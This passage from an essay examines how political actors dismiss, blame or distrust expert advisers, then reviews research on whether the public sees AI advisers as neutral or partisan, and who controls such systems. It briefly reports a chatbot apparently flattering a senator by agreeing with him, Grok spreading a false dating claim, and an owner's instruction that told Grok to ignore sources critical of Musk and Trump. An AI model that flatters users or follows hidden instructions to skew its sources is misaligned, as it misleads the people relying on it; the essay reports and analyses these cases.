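Advisers can also take sides without mentioning a candidate. In June 2020 more than 1,200 people, many of them American health professionals, signed an open letter about the protests against racism. They argued that racism was itself a serious threat to health, and declined to condemn the protests as a risk for spreading COVID-19. They said this position didn't extend to other gatherings, especially protests against stay-at-home orders. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a crowd will infect, but deciding which causes justify those infections is a value judgement. Readers who disagreed with the signatories' politics had some reason to wonder how much of their other advice rested on such judgements.

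### Dismissing the adviser

David Nutt chaired the council that advises the British government on illegal drugs. The council had recommended against moving cannabis into a category with heavier penalties, but the Labour government moved it anyway in January 2009. That October, Nutt published a lecture that criticised the decision and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him a day or so later, on the grounds that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

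Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks, and Nutt set up a rival committee. In 2010 the government published principles that protected advisers' freedom to speak in public. Cannabis stayed in the higher category. The dispute damaged relations between ministers and scientists, but drug experts didn't become a partisan issue, probably because the Conservative opposition supported the dismissal.

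In the United States, by contrast, the parties were already divided over the advisers the Trump administration removed in 2025. On 1 August the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Donald Trump claimed the figures were rigged to make him look bad and fired the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8. Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, but withdrew the nomination in September after economists of different political leanings objected.

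The bureau's staff went on producing the figures by the same methods. Argentina's government went further. In 2007, under the left-wing president Néstor Kirchner, it replaced the official who ran the consumer price index, and reported inflation soon fell well below what shoppers were experiencing. The government later fined private economists who published higher estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for inaccurate data. A new government suspended the index and started a new one in 2016, so for almost ten years Argentina had no official inflation figure that people could rely on.

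The most consequential dismissal was probably that of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who in the United States should get which vaccines. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts its recommendations, they influence what insurers pay for. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme provides for children whose families might not be able to afford them. This formal role made the committee's advice hard to ignore, as with the tax estimates in Congress, but it also gave people a reason to want control of the committee.

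In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of ACIP, the federal vaccine advisory committee. His department's announcement (HHS, 2025) described this as a way to restore public trust. Kennedy (2025), in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, gave conflicts of interest as the reason. He named eight new members two days after the removals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Ousted ACIP members fire back at RFK Jr.'s 'destabilizing' decisions* (2025), the former members warned that the changes could make it harder for people to get vaccines.

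In December the new committee voted to stop recommending routine hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns, and in January 2026 the government cut back the childhood vaccine schedule. Medical societies sued. In March a federal judge suspended the appointments, the committee's votes and the January changes, finding that the appointments had probably broken the law on federal advisory committees (American College of Physicians, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments*, 2026). The order was preliminary, so it applied while the case continued (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026).

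The government appealed, and Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the October hearing, Zorn argued that the committee couldn't meet because the courts might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The government may have a case, because one of the appeal judges couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

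*CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that decisions on vaccine recommendations had come to a standstill by the autumn of 2026. During a measles outbreak, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee (ACIP) couldn't consider whether babies should get an extra early dose of the vaccine. Medical societies published their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of one of the societies, called these a "Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), which quotes him, was published by one of the societies that sued.

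It also quotes Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the federal government's vaccine centre until August 2025, advising doctors to check the federal agency's website against other sources. Kennedy had said he wanted to restore trust among people who doubted the committee. But people who had trusted it now had reasons to doubt its replacement, so the dismissal gave each side its own experts.

### Blame for decisions that advisers only informed

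During the COVID-19 pandemic, advisers became political figures even where nobody dismissed them. In early 2020, British ministers often said they were following the science. In May, when Britain's death toll was among the highest in Europe, the cabinet minister Thérèse Coffey suggested that wrong scientific advice might explain any wrong decisions the government had made.

Ministers made the decisions throughout, as autumn 2020 showed. On 21 September, the government's scientific advisers listed a short lockdown first among measures to consider immediately, but Boris Johnson's government didn't impose a second national lockdown until 5 November. Yet newspapers had already named the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson "Professor Lockdown", and in June 2021 two men grabbed the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, in a London park.

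In Belgium, the virologist Marc Van Ranst spent weeks in hiding with his family in 2021 after a soldier with far-right views stole weapons and threatened him. In a *Nature* survey of 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about the pandemic, 15 percent had received death threats. Scientists with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower.

Sweden's advisers attracted blame for the opposite policy. The Public Health Agency recommended much lighter restrictions than most of Europe had, and the Social Democratic government largely followed its advice. The agency's chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the strategy and received both praise and threats. An official commission concluded in 2022 that the government had relied too heavily on the agency and should have taken the lead. When ministers let an adviser explain and defend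 a policy, voters who dislike the policy will naturally blame the adviser, whom they can't vote out.

Blame for lockdowns may have contributed to a wider loss of trust in scientists. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 61 percent in autumn 2023. Confidence fell much less among Democrats. Too much happened in those years to say how much of the fall came from this blame, from scientists' own mistakes or from politicians' attacks.

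Ministers could blame an AI adviser with even less risk, because it can't resign in protest, as Nutt's colleagues did, or give an interview to correct the record. But if the public had access to the same system, anyone could check whether a minister had described its advice accurately.

### Telling real bias from an unwelcome answer

People who distrust an adviser are sometimes right. A complaint about conflicts of interest on the vaccine committee would have been fair in 2000, when 42.8 percent of its members reported a conflict. By 2024 the figure had fallen to 5 percent, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*, which reports a study in the medical journal JAMA.

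Kennedy had told senators that 97 percent of the members had conflicts of interest. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* compares this with the study's average of 6.2 percent since 2016. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* explains that the claim distorts an audit of disclosure forms from 2007. The audit covered all the agency's advisory committees, and 97 percent of the forms had something missing. Only one of the 17 members Kennedy removed had reported a potential conflict.

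The kind of conflict matters as well as the number. The USC Schaeffer Center, whose researchers worked on the study, found that most of the remaining conflicts were research grants and that hardly any members had income from vaccine makers. Disclosure forms could miss subtler loyalties, such as those from a career spent developing vaccines, but any resulting bias should show in the committee's decisions. Kennedy called the committee a "rubber stamp" for any vaccine, yet it withdrew its recommendation of a rotavirus vaccine in 1999 after reports of bowel blockages and advised against using a nasal flu vaccine in 2016 because it wasn't working well.

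A sincere critic should also apply the same standard to the replacements. At least two of the eight new members had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. This is the kind of financial interest Kennedy had objected to, except that it was against a vaccine maker instead of in favor of one. It doesn't prove that they were biased.

The direction of a statistics office's mistakes is good evidence of whether it is biased. The American jobs figures had been inaccurate, and in September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted jobs by 911,000 over the year to March, about 0.6 percent of the total. But the May and June figures it corrected in August 2025 had been too high, which favored Trump and is hard to explain if officials were trying to hurt him. The bureau had also announced a downward correction of 818,000 in August 2024, which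 embarrassed the Democrats during an election campaign. Trump's standard was less consistent. When good figures came out in 2017, his press secretary quoted him as saying, "They may have been phony in the past, but it's very real now."

Outsiders can sometimes check official statistics by taking their own measurements. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from websites in five Latin American countries between 2007 and 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation in these prices roughly matched the official rate. In Argentina, it was nearly three times the official rate. Because the method worked in the other four countries, the gap was strong evidence that Argentina's official figures were wrong and that people were right to distrust them.

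Reinhart and Rogoff's case is less clear. The spreadsheet error, the missing years and the weighting all lowered their estimate of growth in high-debt countries, which some critics found suspicious. But if each was equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, all three would move it in the same direction a quarter of the time. Reinhart and Rogoff had also published an average of 2.3 percent for these countries in 2012, a year before their critics arrived at 2.2 percent. An honest mistake is therefore more likely than a deliberate one, though that doesn't excuse politicians who kept citing the old figure.

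Most American scientists vote Democratic, which gives conservatives a broader reason to distrust experts. Furnas and colleagues accept that scientists' politics may lead them to study questions whose answers are more useful to the left. That doesn't necessarily make their answers less reliable. In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, Diego Reinero and colleagues (2020) looked at 194 psychology papers whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce. Findings with a liberal slant replicated about as often as findings with a conservative one.

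However, there is direct evidence that researchers' politics can affect their results. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, George Borjas and Nate Breznau analysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support than teams that opposed it. The teams could reach different results without inventing data because they could choose among many defensible ways to analyse it.

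A government that worries about this could give an important question to teams with different politics and publish all their answers. Researchers could run a similar test on an AI adviser in an afternoon. They could change only the user's stated view on immigration and see whether the estimate changes, as in AlgorithmWatch's test with politicians' names. Politicians already accuse AI systems of political bias, and such a test could show whether a particular accusation is fair.

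## Whether the public treats AI as a neutral source or a partisan one

Most voters will react to an AI system's advice without having seen any test of its political bias. In experiments, people have sometimes treated AI as neutral and sometimes as favoring the other side. Which reaction they have seems to depend on what the AI is doing and what they have just heard about it.

### Arguments from the other side

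People often dismiss an argument because they distrust whoever is making it. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, tested whether they are less dismissive when they think it comes from a machine. In four experiments with about 2,100 people, participants read a message that opposed their own view on healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Everyone in an experiment read the same message, but the researchers told some of them that it came from an AI model and others that it came from a human source. Two of the experiments used an argument about universal healthcare:

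| Supposed author | How biased | How informative | How intent on persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (first experiment) | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT (second experiment) | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| An expert on the subject | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

Readers found the same words more informative when they were attributed to ChatGPT rather than to an expert. They also seem to have considered the expert more biased than an ordinary participant, although the expert and the participant were rated in separate experiments. This may be because an expert who argues for a policy looks like an advocate.

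In the other two experiments, people were more receptive to a message about vaccines from Bard, an early Google chatbot, than from a social media influencer, and more receptive to one about gun control from another Google model than from an advocacy group. Those who thought AI had written the gun control message also felt slightly warmer towards the other side, rating it 40.5 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 36.0 among the others.

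Influencers and advocacy groups are weak comparisons for AI, and none of the experiments compared it with an adviser that both parties respect, such as a budget office. Lu and colleagues also say their evidence that people changed their minds is preliminary. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports Tormala's warning that the research didn't depend on whether the messages were accurate. An AI label might therefore help a false argument as much as a true one.

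People also prefer AI when they can choose their own source. In one experiment in *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, 284 participants checked political claims with a reward at stake. They preferred AI to sources from the other party by 0.47 standard deviations and to sources from their own party by 0.23, although they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. When the task was to sort shapes, they preferred AI only to their opponents, not to their own side. Perhaps people know that their allies are not always honest about politics but see no reason for them to be dishonest about shapes.

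People may be more willing to listen to AI because it is a machine, but they are probably persuaded mostly by the facts it presents. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a chatbot no less persuasive when they described it to participants as an expert and implied that it was human. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* provides similar evidence. This suggests that seeing the source as an opponent may matter more than believing it is a machine.

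### AI as a news outlet

Americans were much less receptive to AI when it was presented as a news organisation. For *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts. Each post had a headline and was attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or "AI News", a fictitious outlet said to publish stories without any human involvement. Half the participants picked the post they found more trustworthy in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read.

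| Source of the post | Picked as more trustworthy | Picked to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

The 23-point gap in trust between friendly outlets and AI News overstates the effect of the outlet's name, because Fox and MSNBC never carried headlines that helped the other party. Zoizner and colleagues estimate the gap at 15 points after controlling for the posts' other features. They found that people trusted AI News about as much as an outlet on the other side, even if they generally trusted AI.

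This result appears to be the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks were different. Their participants read an argument, which people can judge to some extent regardless of who wrote it. A headline reports an event, so readers depend on somebody having checked that it happened, and the name "AI News" suggested that nobody had. The name was also new to participants, while the other three sources were famous. Participants weren't asked for their reasons, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, a ministry would do better to publish an AI adviser's reasoning, with a named official who has checked the facts, than to announce only the adviser's conclusion.

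### What a warning of bias does

Lu's participants had no particular reason to think that ChatGPT sided with their political opponents, but politicians are now giving people such reasons. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke" and has signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have warned that AI repeats human prejudices about race and gender.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effects of such attacks in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT, which had three turns to argue for the economists' view and was told not to make up evidence.

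Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read nothing, and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other political side, which could make its answers favour that side. The fourth read the same warning along with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

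Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23 percent and 28 percent. The 28 percent figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people dropped their belief entirely, compared with 22.1 percent after the longer warning. The general caution had almost no effect, so people seem to have minded a bias against their own side much more than the possibility of bias.

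Everything in the longer warning about Altman was true. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticised their party. Both versions worked, and their effects did not differ significantly between the parties. A large AI company deals with politicians of every kind, so an opponent trying to discredit its system will usually find something accurate to quote.

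People who read the longer warning wrote more to ChatGPT than the others did and argued back more, as people do with a political opponent. The warnings also worked on Democrats and Republicans whose mistaken belief went against their party's usual line, so readers weren't only defending their party's positions.

The longer warning also affected attitudes beyond the conversation. It reduced people's willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20 standard deviations, their general trust in chatbots by 0.10, and their support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy by 0.24. An attack on a minister's AI adviser could therefore hurt the minister too, even if the attackers found no mistake in the advice.

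ChatGPT kept most of its influence despite the warnings, however, and the experiment covered only one short conversation with one model. Real accusations could be more effective because voters would hear them many times over several years. But voters would also hear the company's reply and might use the system every day without noticing any bias, which could weaken the effect.

### Fact-checks on X

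People on the social network X already ask AI to settle political arguments in public. A user who doubts a post can reply to it and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether it is true. Until recently, users could also ask Perplexity, a rival chatbot. The latest version of *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counts 1,555,275 such requests in English between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

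Users who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Renault and colleagues also showed fact-checks from the two systems to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Knowing that one came from Perplexity had no such effect. This may be simply because Grok, unlike Perplexity, has a famous owner with well-known political views.

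The reputations have little to do with accuracy. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts, and one version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, so Grok did about as well as a fourth fact-checker would have. The low agreement among professionals suggests that careful people would disagree about the verdict on many political claims. Users also have little besides Grok's name to help them judge its answers. In a sample from early 2026, Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link.

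A chatbot with a partisan reputation can still influence people. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two chatbots built from the same OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated the headline again.

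| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Most participants noticed which way the chatbots leaned, but the lean made little difference. The clearest exception came in the first experiment, where a chatbot from the opposing side did less to raise participants' trust in unwelcome true headlines. More worryingly, a chatbot that called a true headline false did about as much harm as a correct verdict did good, whichever side it was on.

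These results are more encouraging than DiGiuseppe and Robison's, probably for several reasons. In the study by He and colleagues, participants saw which news sites each chatbot used but weren't warned to be suspicious. People also change their minds more easily about an unfamiliar headline than about whether trade makes the country poorer. And participants had to use the chatbot, whereas at home they could have ignored it.

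In the second experiment, participants could choose their chatbot, and 88.8 percent of liberals and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the one on their own side. People may therefore lose more from never consulting a system they consider hostile than from disbelieving its answers. These choices support Shulman's worry that people will pick AI that suits their beliefs, although both chatbots judged between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, partly because the researchers told them to cite professional fact-checkers where possible.

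### Whether the models lean left

Some evidence supports conservatives' complaints about AI. In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six leading models about divisive issues. GPT-5.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and a clearly right-leaning position just once, according to the Post. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

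A one-sided answer isn't always biased. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, rejecting the claim is better than treating both views as equally sound. But few issues that divide the parties are that clear, and many depend on values, as in the case of Ines and Paul. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered the same questions, so the gap between them must come largely from how their makers built them. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* quotes OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the company works to reduce bias.

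Ordinary users see a slant too. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the researchers could make many models more neutral by prompting them to be, and that users trusted the neutral answers more. This is compatible with the choices people made in He and colleagues' experiment, because neither chatbot there was neutral.

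Measurements of slant depend heavily on the method, and Grok is the best example. Musk presents it as an alternative to "woke" AI, but users in Westwood's study rated it the most left-wing of the major models, as Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. The Post found that it gave more right-leaning answers than the other models but still leaned left more often than right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with quizzes that place people on a partisan scale, and Grok was the one noticeable exception to the general pattern. The researchers tested different versions at different times, and a quiz that forces a choice between two statements measures something different from a reader's impression of a long answer. Still, a Republican who prefers Grok because Musk owns it may be getting answers that other Republicans would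 call left-wing.

Chatbots can also be politically slanted in ways that don't fit a left–right scale. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen built imaginary voters from Danish politicians' answers to a political questionnaire, and asked chatbots which party each voter should support. The chatbots' own answers were closest to parties such as the Social Democrats, but they too often recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Some of the chatbots never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, two long-established parties of the right, as a first choice. A test of only whether answers leaned left would not have detected this pattern, and a voter who asked for a recommendation could not have seen it.

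### Trust in AI by party

In recent polls, Republicans trust AI slightly more than Democrats do, though they should trust it much less if people judged AI mainly by the slant of its answers. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,585 American voters in June and asked whether they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics. Of those surveyed, 57 percent had little or no trust in it. The share who trusted it was 39 percent among Republicans, 34 percent among Democrats and 28 percent among independents. The difference between the parties has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so it may be very small. By contrast, Furnas and colleagues found a 32-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans in American politics who trusted scientists at least partly.

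Other polls also show that the public is wary but not yet divided by party. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that in March 2026, 59 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. When NBC News asked the same month which party handles AI better, 20 percent chose the Republicans, 19 percent chose the Democrats, and most of the rest chose neither or thought they were about the same. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, in which about half of voters thought AI tools were biased, and 40 percent of those thought the bias was liberal. So about one voter in five thought AI tools had a liberal bias, far fewer than one would expect from the tests of the models.

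Attitudes to the companies are changing faster. In an annual survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Several other technology companies show a similar change. The change probably reflects Trump's support for the industry and Democrats' greater worry about jobs and wages. It can't be a reaction to the models' answers, which still leaned left. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

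Anthropic's case suggests that a company can quarrel openly with an administration without dividing the public along party lines. Early in 2026 the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In May its reputation score differed by only 1 point between the parties, and it ranked 15th among the 100 companies in the survey, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic may have benefited from being less well known, since voters who have barely heard of a company are unlikely to know its politics.

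Most people also get to know AI through work that has little to do with party politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations with chatbots and found political content in 3.9 percent. Even in those, users mostly wanted information or help with a document, and few expressed an opinion. Someone who has used a chatbot to appeal against a benefits decision has a reason to trust it that did not come from a politician. After the 2024 presidential election, however, political conversations became more emotional and extreme in the United States, but not in other countries. An AI adviser that people trust with forms could still become controversial when it takes a position on an issue that divides the parties.

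### Asking until the right answer comes

Politicians have a reason to quote AI as long as much of the public thinks it is neutral, and selective querying lets them quote it in support of almost anything. A minister can publish the one favourable answer without changing a word. Ten tries are usually enough to get an answer that the system gives a fifth of the time. If the runs are independent, even much rarer answers turn up when someone keeps asking:

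| Chance of an endorsement in each run | At least one in 5 runs | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Selecting among answers also removes most of an answer's value as evidence. Suppose the system is right in 80 percent of runs, and you start out thinking the policy is equally likely to be good or bad. A single endorsement should raise your estimate that it is good to 80 percent. If the minister instead asks up to ten times and stops at the first endorsement, a good policy will almost certainly get one, but so will 89 percent of bad policies, so your estimate should rise only to about 53 percent. The published text would be identical in both cases, so you would need to know how many times the minister had asked.

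In practice, repeated runs of a chatbot aren't fully independent. He and colleagues found that their chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when different people asked about the same headline, so repeating a factual question may achieve little. Switching to a different chatbot is a better way to get a different verdict. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on 13.6 percent of the posts that both had rated, so a user could have had either verdict on those posts by choosing between the two. Changing the wording can also make the desired answer more likely in every run, as AlgorithmWatch did by changing a politician's name.

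In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders filmed himself asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude about AI and privacy. Claude gave alarming answers about how companies collect personal data, and when Sanders asked why they did it, the reply began, "Money, Senator." Techdirt reported in *Bernie Sanders "Interviewed" A Chatbot To Expose AI's Secrets* (2026) that the video got more than two million views within days, and argued that the chatbot was simply agreeing with him.

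Another user then asked about data collection as if he were Donald Trump and got a much milder answer. Gizmodo's *Hey Bernie, That's Not an AI Agent* reports the comparison but notes that much of what Claude told Sanders was already well known. Sanders may have asked only once, since a chatbot that adapts to its user can give an agreeable answer on the first try. The comparison has the same weakness as the video, because its author could also have selected which screenshots to show. Conservatives were unimpressed by the video, and RedState's *'Old Man Yells at Claude'* (2026) mocked Sanders for treating the answers like sworn testimony.

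An AI system's mistakes can be as politically useful as its opinions. In October 2025, large crowds protested against Trump at "No Kings" rallies, and MSNBC aired aerial footage of the one in Boston. Some of Grok's answers wrongly dated the footage to 2017, repeating a claim from a proposed correction on X that another AI system had written and X had never approved (PolitiFact, 2025). Influencers who supported Trump shared screenshots of Grok's claim as proof that the protesters were lying about their numbers, according to a BBC report that The Alaska Current (2025) quotes.

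Senator Ted Cruz made the same accusation against Democrats. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025) blames Grok for his post, but the post didn't mention Grok, so he may have got the claim from someone else. The post later disappeared from his account. Jacobson and Tuquero's *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (2025) established that the footage was real by comparing it with what five local television stations had shown that day.

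Four months earlier, Grok had corrected Cruz himself. According to the AI Incident Database, he had posted a video of violence at protests in Los Angeles, and Grok replied that the footage was probably from May 2020. People could have quoted Grok against either side, using the June answer against Cruz or the October one against his opponents.

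## Who controls the adviser

Republicans and Democrats seem to have responded differently to Grok's fact-checks partly because they knew who owned it. An owner can change what a chatbot tells people. In February 2025, users found that xAI's standing instructions to Grok included a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, and one of the company's co-founders said an employee had added it without permission.

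### The parts of independence

An adviser is independent to the extent that people with a stake in its advice can't determine what that advice will be. For an AI adviser, this depends on who builds it, who pays for it, who writes its instructions, who selects its sources, and who can switch it off or replace it. An adviser can be independent in some of these respects but not others. If a ministry runs a freely available model on its own computers, no company can switch the model off, but the minister's staff can still instruct it to reach the conclusion they want.

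Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, has some legal protection on each point. An act of 2011 sets out most of it, and AI advisers could have something similar:

| Type of control | Protection for the budget office | Possible equivalent for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A committee of MPs can veto the chancellor's choice of senior members | Parliament can veto the choice of supplier |
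| Paying | The Treasury sets its budget for several years at a time | Funding that a minister can't cut after an unwelcome answer |
| Instructing | The office has complete discretion over how it does its work | Instructions that neither the minister nor the company can change alone |
| Selecting sources | The office has a right to the government information it needs | A right to search beyond what the ministry supplies |
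| Removing | The chancellor needs the MPs' consent to dismiss senior members | Notice before a model is withdrawn, and a working copy of the old version |

Even the budget office isn't fully independent. The act forbids it to examine alternatives to government policy, so it can forecast the effects of the chancellor's tax plan but not the opposition's. Legal protection can also be slow. American law requires federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of members, but after Kennedy removed the whole vaccine committee, nine months passed before a judge suspended his replacements.

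AI advisers have almost none of these protections today. A company or ministry can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, and users may not notice because the chatbot's name stays the same. Replacing a model also changes more than replacing an official does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept its staff and methods when it lost its commissioner, whereas a new model replaces all of these at once.

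### The Emirates' Cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more formal place in government than almost any other country has. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, it would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies to analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice.

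In September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject that comes before ministers, compare it with practice abroad and national priorities, and make recommendations. They also track whether departments carry out decisions. These details come from an official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. It doesn't mention the system promised in 2025.

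The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Such a list can keep out false or outdated material, and web pages written to mislead AI systems. But whoever approves the sources has a lot of control over the advice. Suppose the Cabinet were considering longer rest breaks for construction workers in summer. If the list included employers' figures on delays but no medical studies of heatstroke, the advisers could reason perfectly and still recommend against the breaks. The government didn't publish the list in its announcement or name the people who approve it.

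The system's role in issuing decisions is also unclear. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a way of issuing its decisions "within a governed framework" with support from AI agents and the Cabinet AI Advisor. The stated aims were to keep work going and decide quickly. The AI might write up and circulate what ministers have already decided, or it might settle routine matters between meetings, which would make it more than an adviser.

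The announcement leaves several other things open:

- which company or agency built the advisers, and which models they run on
- who writes their instructions
- whether ministers must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation
- whether anyone outside the government will ever see the recommendations

It does promise to keep Cabinet business confidential. That is normal for cabinets, but confidentiality makes it a private adviser like the ones Shulman expects leaders to have. Ministers may find it very useful, but nobody else can tell whether the advice was good or whether ministers followed it.

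The Emirates are also expanding their use of AI outside the Cabinet. In late November the government presented a platform called FedAI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Two days later, Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reported that 17 AI partners had joined a plan to transform half of government operations within two years. If one of those partners also supplied the Cabinet's adviser, its product would be assessing a programme the company was making money from.

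### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government promised more for its system than the Emirates did. Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible" (DW). The government also produced a speech for Diella to give to parliament, which said it was "not here to replace people" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

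Diella was never legally a minister. The decree approving the 16-member cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning", so it is at least clear who should answer for it. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes how the actor Anila Bisha had to sue the government over the use of her face and voice for the avatar. The government denies misusing her likeness.

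The agency AKSHI built Diella with help from Microsoft. Koha reports that AKSHI also controls the public online systems that Diella belongs to. The agency is under the prime minister's authority, according to the Tirana Times.

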